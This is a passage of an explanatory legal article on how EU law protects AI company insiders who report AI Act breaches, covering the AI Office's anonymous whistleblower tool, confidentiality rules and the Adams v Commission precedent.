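# Whistleblower protection for AI company insiders under EU law: anonymous inboxes and promises of confidentiality

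## Who reports, to whom, and what can protect them

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing that one has come across through work. The main European law on it is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, which requires member states to provide reporting channels and to protect people who report breaches of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, those breaches have included infringements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. People who work for or with AI companies can report suspected infringements to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems and all general-purpose AI models (models, such as large language models, that can perform many different tasks). The AI Office has run an anonymous inbox for such reports since November 2025.

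In a hypothetical case, a safety engineer in Dublin works for a provider, the AI Act's term for a company that develops an AI model or system and places it on the EU market. Before her employer released its newest language model, her team ran twelve tests of how it could be misused. In one test, the model gave a novice real help with breaking into a power company's network. Some months later, the AI Office asks for the model's technical documentation, and the company sends it. The engineer opens the file to check a date and sees that it lists only eleven tests.

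The officials in Brussels now hold a document that looks complete. On paper, they have strong powers to look further. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets them enter a company's EU premises, copy its records and question its staff if they supervise its AI system, such as a chatbot built on the provider's own model. But a request for information has to specify what the officials want, and they need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they open a formal investigation. They could ask for every test the company ever ran, but they would depend on the company to list them. The engineer knows that there were twelve tests. She may also know who took the missing one out, and whether a fault in the test justified leaving it out.

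An engineer who reports her company could be dismissed. Part of her pay may be in shares that she forfeits if she leaves before a set date. The company could also sue her for breaking the secrecy clause in her contract or for disclosing a trade secret. If she comes from outside the EU, her residence permit may depend on the job. Article 19 of the Whistleblower Directive lists fifteen forms of retaliation, including dismissal, bad references, blacklisting across an industry and psychiatric referrals, and the list is open-ended. It includes financial loss, which should cover the forfeited shares. The Directive does not deal with immigration status. If her permit lapses after an unlawful dismissal, she can still sue over the dismissal, but she may have to do so from abroad unless a court grants interim relief in time.

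### Anonymity, confidentiality and protection against retaliation

People often speak of "protecting whistleblowers" as if it were one thing. It is at least three, and they work in different ways.

Anonymity means that nobody, including the recipient, knows who sent the report. If the engineer writes through a mailbox that never asks for her name, the AI Office does not have it and cannot disclose it, whether through carelessness or under a court order. However, officials may find it harder to judge how far to trust her. Anonymity also depends on facts that no official controls. If only four people ever saw the twelfth test, anyone who learns what the report is about has four suspects.

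Under confidentiality, the recipient knows or could work out who the reporter is, and undertakes not to tell others. Suppose the engineer signs her report. Officials can now call her and ask for the test logs, and she relies on their conduct and the law that binds them to protect her identity. Article 16 of the Directive forbids disclosing a reporter's identity beyond the authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent. The ban also covers any other information from which someone could deduce that identity. This matters more to the engineer than the ban on disclosing her identity itself, since a mention of the twelfth test could expose her almost as surely as her signature. An authority may still disclose the identity where the law obliges it to, in an investigation or in court proceedings, including to safeguard the rights of defence of the accused. The disclosure must be necessary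 and proportionate, and the authority must normally tell the reporter first and explain its reasons in writing.

The Directive addresses these rules to the member states and is concerned with national authorities, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission. Article 78 of the AI Act sets a separate confidentiality rule for the Commission. In the Council of the European Union's text, the article lists trade secrets, inspections and investigations, and security interests among the things to protect. It does not mention the identity of people who report, although the words "in particular" leave the list open. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office has also committed to using encryption and restricting which staff can see a report.

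Protection against retaliation is meant for cases where the employer knows, or thinks it knows, who made the report. The law forbids the employer to punish that person. It cannot stop a manager from dismissing an engineer, but it gives her a claim afterwards and can expose the company to penalties.

Anonymity, confidentiality and protection against retaliation can each fail while the others hold. Suppose an engineer reports anonymously but attaches a file with her username in its properties. An official who notices the username can identify her, but if the official keeps quiet, her employer learns nothing. If her employer later finds out another way, Article 6 of the Directive still protects her against retaliation, because it covers people who report anonymously and are later identified.

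Suppose an official carelessly forwards the text of an unsigned report to the company. This breaches confidentiality, but the whistleblower may remain anonymous if the text gives few clues to her identity. If she had signed the report, only the ban on retaliation would now protect her from dismissal.

It can also happen that nobody leaks anything. Her manager simply remembers that she was the one who objected to dropping the test, and puts her on the list for the next round of redundancies. The AI Office has kept its word and no one can prove who wrote the report, but she is out of a job. To use the law she has to give up what was left of her anonymity, since the Directive makes the employer justify the dismissal only once she has established that she did report. (If the manager guesses wrong and dismisses a teammate, the teammate may have a claim too. The Directive extends its protection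 to colleagues connected with the reporter who could suffer retaliation.)

From November 2025, when the AI Office opened its inbox, insiders could report anonymously or in confidence. But the Commission warned, according to eucrim, that the Directive's protection against retaliation would not automatically apply until 2 August 2026. If an employer discovered in spring 2026 that an engineer had reported it, she might have had no claim under the Directive, even if the AI Office had kept her identity confidential.

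### What the Whistleblower Directive provides

A directive sets minimum standards that each member state then writes into its own law, so the engineer in Dublin would in practice invoke an Irish statute. The deadline for writing this directive into national law was 17 December 2021.

Besides employees, the Whistleblower Directive covers the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. A contractor's employee who labels training data and a researcher who left last year therefore have the same standing as an engineer on the AI company's staff. A colleague who helps the engineer report is also protected.

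The Directive's geographic reach is less clear, because no article settles it expressly. This matters a lot for AI companies, many of which have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States. In an overview written for insiders, Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AI Whistleblower Initiative) take the view that EU law must govern the working relationship. By their account, someone based in the EU on a foreign contract qualifies, and so does someone based elsewhere on an EU contract, whatever their citizenship. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract who ran the same twelve tests would then fall outside the Directive.

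To be protected, the reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that her information is true and concerns a breach within the Directive's scope. Reasonable suspicions count, and so do breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. She keeps her protection even if the twelfth test turns out to have rested on a software bug and the company had good reason to drop it. Someone who knowingly reports false information is not protected and faces penalties.

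She can report to the company, to a national authority or to an EU body such as the AI Office. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Member states are to encourage people to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but the engineer may go straight to a national authority, which is called external reporting. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback (six in justified cases). She is protected on the same conditions if she reports to an EU body. The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies and national authorities must accept anonymous reports.

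Protection for public reporting, to the press or on social media, has much stricter conditions. The engineer qualifies if she first reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally beforehand, and nobody took appropriate action in time. She also qualifies if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authority would bring retaliation or be unlikely to get the breach addressed. A model that helps novices attack power networks might meet the danger test, but a gap in a document alone probably would not. An engineer who posts about such a gap on the evening she finds it therefore risks having no protection. Koivula and Koch add that member states have implemented this route differently in national law, often as a last resort.

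Article 21 frees reporters from liability for breaking the secrecy clause if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and Article 24 stops an employer from contracting out of this protection. Sending the AI Office the missing test result should therefore be safe, but sending the company's entire test archive, or the model itself, is much harder to defend as necessary. The Directive does not excuse obtaining information by a criminal offence such as hacking, and it leaves unchanged the rules on classified information and lawyers' privileged communications. If the engineer finds a memo in which the company's lawyers discuss the missing test, she should take advice before sending it.

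### What an insider might report under the AI Act

Of the AI Act's duties, three groups matter most to people inside the companies that build large models.

The 2026 amending regulation added two bans to the Act's list of prohibited practices, effective 2 December 2026: AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider can break these bans without intending such output if the system's design makes it foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Outsiders may come across the images, but the company's own engineers can say whether it knew for months that its filter was failing.

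The duty at issue in the invented case is documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation that covers the testing process "and the results of its evaluation", and must supply it to the AI Office on request. A file that omits one of twelve results looks like a breach of that rule. Providers that release a model openly, with its parameters, are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

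In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable models could do, for example to public safety or to society as a whole. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists four further duties for providers of these models: evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assessing and reducing systemic risks; tracking and reporting serious incidents; and keeping the model adequately secure against cyberattack. Each duty leaves evidence inside the company that an outsider would struggle to find. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for providers of general-purpose models, and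 7% or €35 million for banned practices.

Some of insiders' concerns are, or may be, outside the scope of these rules. The 2026 amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, until December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. An insider who reports today that a recruitment tool was never properly tested is reporting a breach of a duty that does not yet bind anyone. Koivula and Koch also think it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This would be a serious gap if the danger came from a model the company has not released.

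The AI Office is the obvious recipient for most reports about large models. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, along with those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

Article 87 links the AI Act to the Directive in a single sentence. Springlex's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* reproduces the Official Journal text, under which the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements" of the AI Act and its safeguards cover anyone who reports them. The article has no starting date of its own, so it took effect on the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the article. Before then, some reports about AI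 might already have come under the Directive as matters of product safety, consumer protection, data protection or information security, according to the Commission, which is quoted in Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

Readers should check Article 87 in the official text, because some websites print more than the legislature adopted. INNOQ's *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* includes two paragraphs that are not in the law, one obliging authorities to set up reporting mechanisms and one entitling reporters to complain to the AI Office. An engineer who reports to the AI Office gets her protection from Article 6(4) of the Directive, which treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority.

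## The AI Office's anonymous inbox

The engineer in Dublin could tell the AI Office about the twelfth test through the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, a web form with a mailbox attached. The Office opened the tool on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission, she can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name.

Eucrim and AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) both summarize the rules the AI Office has adopted for handling reports. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, connects insiders at AI companies with pro bono lawyers. It advised on the drafting of the reporting tool's policies, so it knows them well but is not an independent judge of them. It also admits that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

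### One report from start to finish

The engineer writes on Monday 5 October 2026, at home and on her own laptop. She describes the missing test and uploads two files: the list of eleven tests that the company sent to Brussels, and her team's log of the twelfth. After she submits the form, she has a case number and a password, as is usual with mailboxes of this kind. She uses both to log in to a secure inbox, where she and the officials can exchange messages. The inbox isn't linked to an email address, so nobody can send her a new password if she loses hers. She would probably have to file a second report and explain that it belongs with the first.

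The inbox lets officials ask an anonymous source questions, which they could not do with an unsigned letter. In *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement*, Hinck and van den Boom (2025) examine the drawbacks of anonymity for informants and the Commission when people report on the largest online platforms. They point out that an authority has to justify relying on an anonymous source and will not open an investigation if it cannot verify the claims.

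The inbox makes verification easier because an official can ask the engineer which version of the model the team tested, or whether a fault in the test might explain the omission. But each answer can also narrow down who could have written it. If the official asks who was in the room when the team dropped the test, the engineer may be safer not replying.

The AI Office should first confirm that it has the engineer's report. Eucrim says it has seven working days to do so, while AIWI says "7 days". Working days is the better reading, because eucrim is more exact and also counts the next deadline in working days, while AIWI may be repeating the seven days that the Directive allows national authorities. If she sent her report on Monday 5 October, the deadline would be Wednesday the 14th rather than Monday the 12th, so she has no reason to worry yet if she has heard nothing by the 12th.

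The AI Office should tell her within fourteen working days whether it is competent, meaning whether the law puts it in charge of the matter. The deadline would be 23 October if the count starts from her submission. The office is clearly competent in her case, which concerns the documentation of a general-purpose model. It probably would not be if she had reported a small company's recruitment software. AIWI expects the AI Office to refer such cases to the right national channel, but some national authorities may not accept anonymous reports.

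Feedback is due within three months, by 5 January 2027, or within six months in exceptional cases. AIWI describes this as an update on the results of the investigation, which is probably an overstatement. The Directive defines feedback as information about what the authority has done or plans to do, and why. A message that the AI Office has asked the company for its test records, or that it is closing the case, would meet that definition. The investigation could take much longer.

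### What the platform protects

The AI Office runs the tool on an outside supplier's software. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives an Integrity Line web address for the tool. Integrity Line is a reporting platform from the Munich company EQS Group, and companies also use it for their internal hotlines.

EQS Group describes an encryption scheme that uses pairs of 2,048-bit keys. Anyone can lock a report with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can open it. EQS says it leaves the keys "in the customer's hands", which here would mean the AI Office's. In *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline*, the company adds that it can never read its customers' reports. If so, anyone who stole data from EQS's servers would get unreadable text, and so would a court that ordered EQS to hand over its data.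 This matters more because EQS keeps backups for several years.

EQS is less clear about where the encryption happens. If the engineer's browser encrypts the report, readable text never leaves her laptop. If EQS's server encrypts it on arrival, the server briefly handles the readable text, and she has to trust whoever runs that server.

The company also sells AI features that translate, summarise and rank reports. These features need readable text, so a customer who switches them on must let some system process the decrypted report. It is unclear whether the AI Office uses these features, but it must translate reports somehow, since it accepts them in 24 languages and, according to AIWI, three people receive them all.

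EQS promises not to store IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), location data or information about the reporter's device. The promise covers only EQS's own records, not her employer's. Encryption hides what she types but usually not which site she is visiting, and this site's address contains the words "AI Act whistleblower". If she had opened it over the office network, the company's logs could have recorded her visit.

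EQS Group also promises in *Give your people a safe way to speak up* to keep no metadata that could trace a report back to a person, but it does not explain whether this covers uploaded files. The engineer should assume that the AI Office will receive any username in a document's properties along with the document.

The platform does log each action case handlers take, with the time. If her report leaked, this log could help establish who had opened it and when.

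The Commission promised "certified encryption mechanisms" when it launched the tool, the Law Society Gazette reported. The main certificate that EQS cites is ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. To award it, an auditor checks that an organisation identifies its risks and uses controls to manage them, but does not try to unmask an anonymous reporter. EQS also cites an audit by the accounting firm PwC of how the platform handles personal data, and regular tests in which outside specialists try to break in. Those tests are more relevant to a reporter, but EQS describes their scope and not their results.

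SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (August 2026) found that EQS complies with a data-protection code for cloud companies. On IT security, SCOPE Europe relied on the ISO certificate, confirming that it was valid and making no further in-depth checks. On other matters, such as subcontractors and staff training, it relied largely on what EQS told it, with follow-up questions and samples. Its task did not include examining whether the platform keeps reporters anonymous. The report also notes that each customer chooses whether the platform runs on Amazon's cloud in the EU or on private clouds in Germany, France or Switzerland, so the certificates do not show where the AI Office's data is held.

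The engineer's main concern is that nothing on the platform can be traced to her, and for that she depends mainly on EQS's word and on how the AI Office has set up its copy. None of this suggests that the platform leaks, and the certificates make carelessness at EQS less likely.

### A voluntary promise of confidentiality

If the engineer signs her report, or if officials work out her name from the test log, she depends on their discretion.

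According to AIWI, the AI Office has promised that three dedicated staff members will receive all reports and will share identifying information with third parties only with the reporter's consent. The Commission says it has documented internal procedures to protect reporters' identities, and AIWI mentions training for the staff. AIWI also says the AI Office is the first EU-level body to voluntarily accept the confidentiality standard that the Directive sets for national authorities. The European Commission's *Securing the Digital Space*, which presents an older inbox for reports about online platforms, refers to data-protection law and encryption but does not mention the Directive.

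The AI Office had to volunteer its promise of confidentiality because the Directive does not bind it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in its *Guidelines on processing* that the Directive is "not applicable" to those institutions. Through Irish law, the Directive therefore restrains the engineer's employer but not the officials she writes to. Hinck and van den Boom see a similar mismatch in the Commission's inbox for reports about the largest platforms, where the legislature tied a Directive written for 27 national systems to a single channel in Brussels.

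The AI Office has adopted Article 16 of the Directive as its standard. The article's main rule, that the reporter's identity may not be disclosed without their explicit consent, works as well for the AI Office as for a national authority. The exception for disclosures required by law is harder to transfer, because it applies only "in the context of investigations by national authorities or judicial proceedings", and an AI Office investigation is neither. On a strict reading, the AI Office would have to keep the engineer's name to itself throughout its own investigation and could disclose it only to a court or for a national authority's case. On a looser reading, the AI Office would count as the national authority and could use the exception whenever the accused company's rights of defence required it.

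AIWI's summary mentions the need for consent but no exceptions. The engineer should not conclude that there are none, because a policy cannot override a court order or remove a company's right to see the evidence that the Commission has gathered against it, known as access to the file.

Article 16's safeguards also have a gap, because the authority need not warn the reporter before disclosing her identity if the warning would jeopardise the investigation or the court case. She might then learn of the disclosure only afterwards, perhaps from her employer. The article's last paragraph is more reassuring for someone who has sent in confidential test results, because it forbids authorities to use or disclose trade secrets beyond what they need to follow up the report.

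If an Irish authority exposed her, it could face penalties under Irish law, because Article 23 of the Directive obliges member states to punish breaches of Article 16. If the AI Office exposed her, no Irish regulator could fine the Commission for it. She would have other options, none of them designed for whistleblowers:

- She could complain to the EDPS that the Commission had mishandled her personal data. The EDPS can order the Commission to change its practice and can fine it if it disobeys. This route rests on data-protection law, which binds the Commission whatever its policy promises.
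- She could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. A broken promise is the kind of thing the Ombudsman looks into, but the Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission.
- She could sue the Commission for damages in the EU courts, as an exposed informant in a competition case did successfully in the 1980s. She would have to prove that the Commission acted unlawfully and that this caused her loss.

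In court, the voluntary promise would probably only supplement the duty of professional secrecy that the EU treaties already impose on Commission officials. A judge could use the policy to work out how much care the AI Office owed her. The policy might carry more weight than that, because the Court of Justice has held, in a case about the Commission's guidelines on fines, that an institution that publishes rules for its own conduct cannot depart from them in an individual case without good reason. It is an open question whether this also applies to a confidentiality policy. A judgment would also come years after the harm, and she would still have to show that the leak came from the AI Office and not from gossip at her own company.

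### Who may report, and about whom

In its FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission invites reports from much the same groups of people as the Directive covers. AIWI notes that people can report from anywhere, though the tool gives an engineer in California only confidentiality.

Insiders can use the inbox to report only on companies that the AI Office supervises. These include every provider of a general-purpose model. Which providers of AI systems it supervises has been more complicated to determine since July 2026, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 rewrote the AI Office's remit.

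PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the systems a provider builds on its own model include those built by other companies in the same corporate group, so a chatbot that a subsidiary builds on its parent company's model counts. The AI Office supervises the AI systems of platforms and search engines including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn, Amazon's store and Google Search. Someone who works on an AI ranking system at TikTok can now write to the AI Office, even if the system does not involve a large language model.

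The Commission's complaints page lists three exceptions that stay with national authorities even when the provider built the system on its own model: AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure, and in the administration of justice and democratic processes. PPC Land found that the regulation's list is longer and includes systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. An insider at a bank who relied on the Commission's list could write to the wrong authority. She should learn of the mistake when the AI Office decides whether it is competent to handle her report, and AIWI expects her to remain protected against retaliation despite it.

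The staff of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work without having developed it, can probably use the tool too, at least where the AI Office supervises the system. This is not quite certain, because the Commission's page on the tool mentions only people connected to providers. Its page on complaints also mentions deployers, as does Latvijas Banka.

A more troubling problem is that the AI Office invites reports that the law may not protect. At the launch, according to AIWI, the Commission welcomed information about breaches of the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Many activities can endanger public trust without breaking any law, but the Directive protects only people who reasonably believe that they are reporting a breach within its scope. A researcher might report that her company's chatbot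 makes lonely users dependent on it, even though she does not think this is illegal. The Commission invited such reports, but she may have no protection if her employer finds out. AIWI sees an advantage in the wide invitation, since the AI Office can assess her concern and reply to it even if no one has broken a rule. That is true, but the possible lack of protection gives her a good reason to stay anonymous when she contacts the Office.

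### Two channels that require a name

The AI Office has two other channels for suspected infringements, and people could easily confuse them with the whistleblower tool. Neither accepts anonymous reports.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, and probably to a deployer | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes, if the reporter wishes |
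| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, but not the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Channel for downstream providers (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build an AI system on another company's general-purpose model | That model provider's duties in Articles 53 to 55 | No |

The complaint tool is a web form on the same platform. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves so it can assess and handle their complaint. It passes the complaint to a national authority only with their prior consent. Downstream providers have to email a signed form and explain why they qualify, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

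Of the three channels, only the whistleblower tool will take the Dublin engineer's report. The complaint tool excludes Article 53, which contains the duty to document test results, and the third channel is for companies that build on the model. An outside researcher who found the same gap would have no formal channel, because she has no professional connection to the provider.

Downstream providers run a commercial risk when they complain. A small company complains about its model supplier under its own name, and the supplier may well see the complaint. According to PPC Land's account of the channel's privacy statement, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after it closes the file. Case handlers in other departments can see the data, as can national authorities and outside experts where their work requires it. The accused company also gets access to the file when it defends itself.

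That privacy statement shows how many people can become involved once a report turns into a case, although it does not govern the whistleblower tool. Three officials may be enough to receive the engineer's report, but investigating a large AI company takes more people, so at some point the three have to tell colleagues what she wrote, or at least what to look for. How much they pass on, and in what form, matters as much as the number of officials who open the inbox.

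### What the AI Office can do with a report

For the inbox's first eight months, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could read reports about large models but could not use its enforcement powers against their providers. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

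The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts fill part of the gap. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Experts like these could judge whether a fault in the twelfth test justified leaving it out, but each one who reads the log might also recognise where it came from.

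The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received or how many led to action. Insiders deciding whether to risk using it therefore have only the Commission's promises to rely on.

Even where the AI Office could use its formal powers, it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which it calls the first tool of choice. It may use those powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. A dialogue gives the company time to tidy its records before anyone demands them, but it can also help protect the engineer. Officials who already discuss testing with the company every few weeks can ask whether its list of tests is complete without necessarily revealing that they received a tip.

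How the AI Office words that question may decide whether the engineer stays anonymous. If it asks about a test involving a power company's network, it tells the AI company that someone has talked, and roughly who. If it asks for the records of every cybersecurity test from that year, it reveals much less, but it has more to read and the company has more room to leave things out. It could also ask for access to the model and repeat the test. If the model again helped a novice break into a network, the AI Office would have its own evidence of the danger and would not need to show anyone the engineer's log. It would still have to prove that the company had known of the result and left it out.

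## Competition cases: an exposed source, an anonymous document and an inbox

Officials who receive a leaked document have to find out whether it is genuine, and the company that wrote it is best placed to tell them. The Commission's competition department faced this problem half a century before the AI Office existed. It investigates cartels, in which companies secretly agree not to compete, and abuses by companies that dominate a market. It needs insiders because most of the evidence is in private files. In two of its cases, the EU's highest court ruled on what the Commission owes insiders and what it may do with their documents.

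### The vitamin papers

In February 1973 Stanley Adams, a Maltese manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, wrote to the European commissioner for competition about the company's vitamin sales. He marked the letter personal and confidential, and *The Price of Whistle blowing* (Fabri, 2012) reprints part of it, including his request "not to let my name be connected with this matter". Adams offered to supply documents and, after leaving Roche that summer, to testify on oath in any court. He mentioned that he was going to start a meat-processing business near Rome.

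In *Report on the Adams case*, Donnez (1980) told the European Parliament that the Commission had later found that Roche's contracts either required customers to buy all or most of their vitamins from Roche or gave them rebates for doing so. When a dominant company does this, its competitors can struggle to sell anything.

Adams met two Commission officials in Brussels in April 1973. That month and in July he sent them photocopies of internal papers, including fourteen notes headed "Management Information" and a letter from Roche's president to its directors. Adams left the company at the end of October and moved to Italy with his wife and children the following April.

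The European Court of Justice described what happened next in its judgment in *Adams v Commission* (1985). In October 1974 Commission officials visited Roche's subsidiaries in Paris and Brussels, hoping to obtain the same papers there, which would have made it unnecessary to use Adams's copies. Roche's staff denied all knowledge of the papers. Rihoux, one of the officials, later testified that the officials read passages aloud without showing the pages, and that this failed too. The officials then had to choose between dropping a strong case and showing Roche what they had. They made new photocopies, covered the markings and handwritten notes that they thought could point to a source, and gave the copies to Roche's staff, who in return confirmed that the papers were genuine.

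The officials had removed every clue they could recognise, but unlike Roche, they did not know which people at the company had received which notes.

On 8 November Roche's lawyer, Alder, came to Brussels to find out how the Commission had obtained the papers. He hinted that if the Commission identified its informant, Roche would supply the data the investigation needed and would not press for a prosecution. Otherwise Roche would have to file a complaint for economic espionage under Article 273 of the Swiss Penal Code, and he explained what the article contained. The officials in the room agreed to consider telling him whether the source was a Roche employee. Schlieder, who headed the department, overruled them because the Commission never disclosed who its informants were. The Commission told Alder this on 6 December. Twelve days later he filed a complaint against persons unknown, using the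 photocopies to argue that Adams was the main suspect.

Nobody told Adams, and when he crossed the Swiss border with his family on 31 December, the police arrested him. They held him in solitary confinement and did not let him contact his family. They also questioned his wife, who killed herself on 10 January 1975. The authorities released him in March on bail of 25,000 francs. The Commission later reimbursed the bail and paid his lawyers.

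In June 1976 the Commission fined Roche 300,000 units of account (a forerunner of the euro), which the Court later cut to 200,000. Three weeks after the fine, a Basel court convicted Adams in his absence and gave him a one-year suspended sentence. According to Donnez, the offences were economic espionage and betrayal of trade secrets. Two higher courts rejected his appeals.

Donnez thought the convictions were hard to reconcile with a trade agreement that Switzerland had signed with the European Economic Community in 1972. The agreement treated the abuse of a dominant position as incompatible with its proper functioning, so it was doubtful whether Roche had any secret worth protecting. The Swiss courts instead applied an article that dated back to decrees of 1914 and 1935 against foreign spying. Adams could not force the Commission to raise this with Switzerland. In a companion case, also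 called *Adams v Commission*, the Court held that referring a dispute to the agreement's joint committee was a political decision that an individual cannot challenge.

Roche had argued in its appeal against the fine that the papers had reached the Commission unlawfully. It then withdrew the argument and filed the papers with the court, so the judges did not have to decide whether the Commission may use documents that an employee has taken in breach of another country's criminal law.

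### What the Commission owed Adams

Adams sued the Commission in 1983. The Court began with Article 214 of the treaty then in force, now Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, "in particular" information about companies. The Court took "in particular" to mean that the principle is general and also covers confidential information from private individuals. It applies above all when someone volunteers information and asks for anonymity. An institution that accepts the information must respect that condition.

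Article 339 binds the AI Office's officials as well as those in the competition department. The engineer in Dublin would therefore have a right to secrecy if she asked for it, even if the AI Office had never adopted a confidentiality policy.

The Commission argued that its duty had ended when Adams left Roche, because he had offered to testify in open court from then on and had not sent his new address. The Court disagreed. Adams had set no time limit on his request, and his offer to testify was not a general waiver, because a witness in court has a formal summons and procedural guarantees that a source does not have when officials disclose his name.

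Adams had made his request for confidentiality in a letter, so the Court did not need to resolve conflicting testimony about his meeting with two officials in Brussels. Adams testified that the officials had also promised not to mention his name during the investigation, but Rihoux, one of the two, testified that confidentiality had not come up at the meeting.

Adams complained about a February 1975 telephone call in which Schlieder confirmed to Alder that Adams was the Commission's informant. (Schlieder later said he could not remember the call.) This was the only time the Commission directly disclosed his identity, yet the Court did not hold it liable for the call. By then Adams had admitted to the Swiss police that he had given the Commission information, and he had arranged for an anonymous letter asking the Commission to help him. The Commission could hardly have helped without confirming,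 at least indirectly, who he was.

The photocopies had done far more harm, leading to his arrest and giving the Swiss courts further evidence against him. The Court found that the Commission had been imprudent to hand them over without consulting him, since it did not know how Roche circulated its papers and could not be sure that its own precautions were enough. But the Court left open whether handing over the papers would have made the Commission liable if nothing else had gone wrong, so Fabri goes too far in concluding that it placed full responsibility on the officials.

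The Commission lost because of what it failed to do after Alder's visit. From that day it knew that Roche was determined to find the source and which criminal law Roche would use. The officials thought the threat was a bluff and assumed that Adams would not go back to Switzerland. The Court held that they should have done everything they could to warn him and should have asked him how to respond to Alder's offer. That decision was Adams's to make. He might have preferred to be named in exchange for a promise that Roche would not press charges, even though Schlieder's refusal to name a source looks like the safest course. The Commission did not have Adams's address, but his first letter had mentioned a meat business near Rome. Nobody at the Commission tried to find him, although almost a month passed between Alder's visit and the final refusal.

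The Court then halved the Commission's liability because Adams had been negligent too. He had not told the officials that the papers could identify him, although he was best placed to know this. He had not asked them how the investigation was going or how they might use the papers. And he had gone back to Switzerland without enquiring further, although he should have known the risk he ran under Swiss law.

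Fabri calls this part of the judgment outrageous. In his view, an informant has no right to follow an investigation and should keep contact to a minimum, so it makes no sense to blame Adams for not asking. That seems right about the progress of the case, which the Commission might well have refused to discuss, but less convincing about the papers. Adams knew how Roche distributed them and the officials did not, so a warning from him might have stopped them from using the papers outside their own offices. He explained that it had never occurred to him that they would. Most people who have never been through an investigation would probably assume the same, which is a reason to make the officials responsible for asking.

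How much money he received is uncertain. According to Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament, the Commission had made him a voluntary payment of £25,000 in May 1980, two months after Donnez's committee called for one. The Court gave the parties nine months to agree on damages. In late July 1986, a minister said the government still expected an offer before the 7 August deadline (Hansard, *Mr Stanley Adams*, 1986). Fabri quotes £200,000, about 40% of Adams's costs, from a Wikipedia entry that dates the agreement to 1985. That date cannot be right, so the amount may be wrong too.

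### An unnamed source in the steel tubes cartel

The Commission had shown Roche the papers to get the company to confirm that they were genuine. Two decades later, it used a document whose origin nobody could confirm, and the company it fined went to court over it.

The case concerned seamless steel tubes for the oil and gas industry. Four European and four Japanese producers had met about twice a year as the "Europe-Japan Club" and agreed, among other things, to stay out of one another's home markets. At a meeting in Tokyo in November 1993 they discussed how to share markets with Latin American producers. Four years later an informant who was not involved in the proceedings gave the Commission a document from that meeting. It contained a "sharing key", a formula for dividing up the market.

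The informant said that he had received the document from a sales agent of one of the producers, but did not name the agent. The accused companies therefore learned neither person's name. The Commission apparently knew who the informant was and withheld his name, but it could not have disclosed the agent's name even under a court order, because it did not know it.

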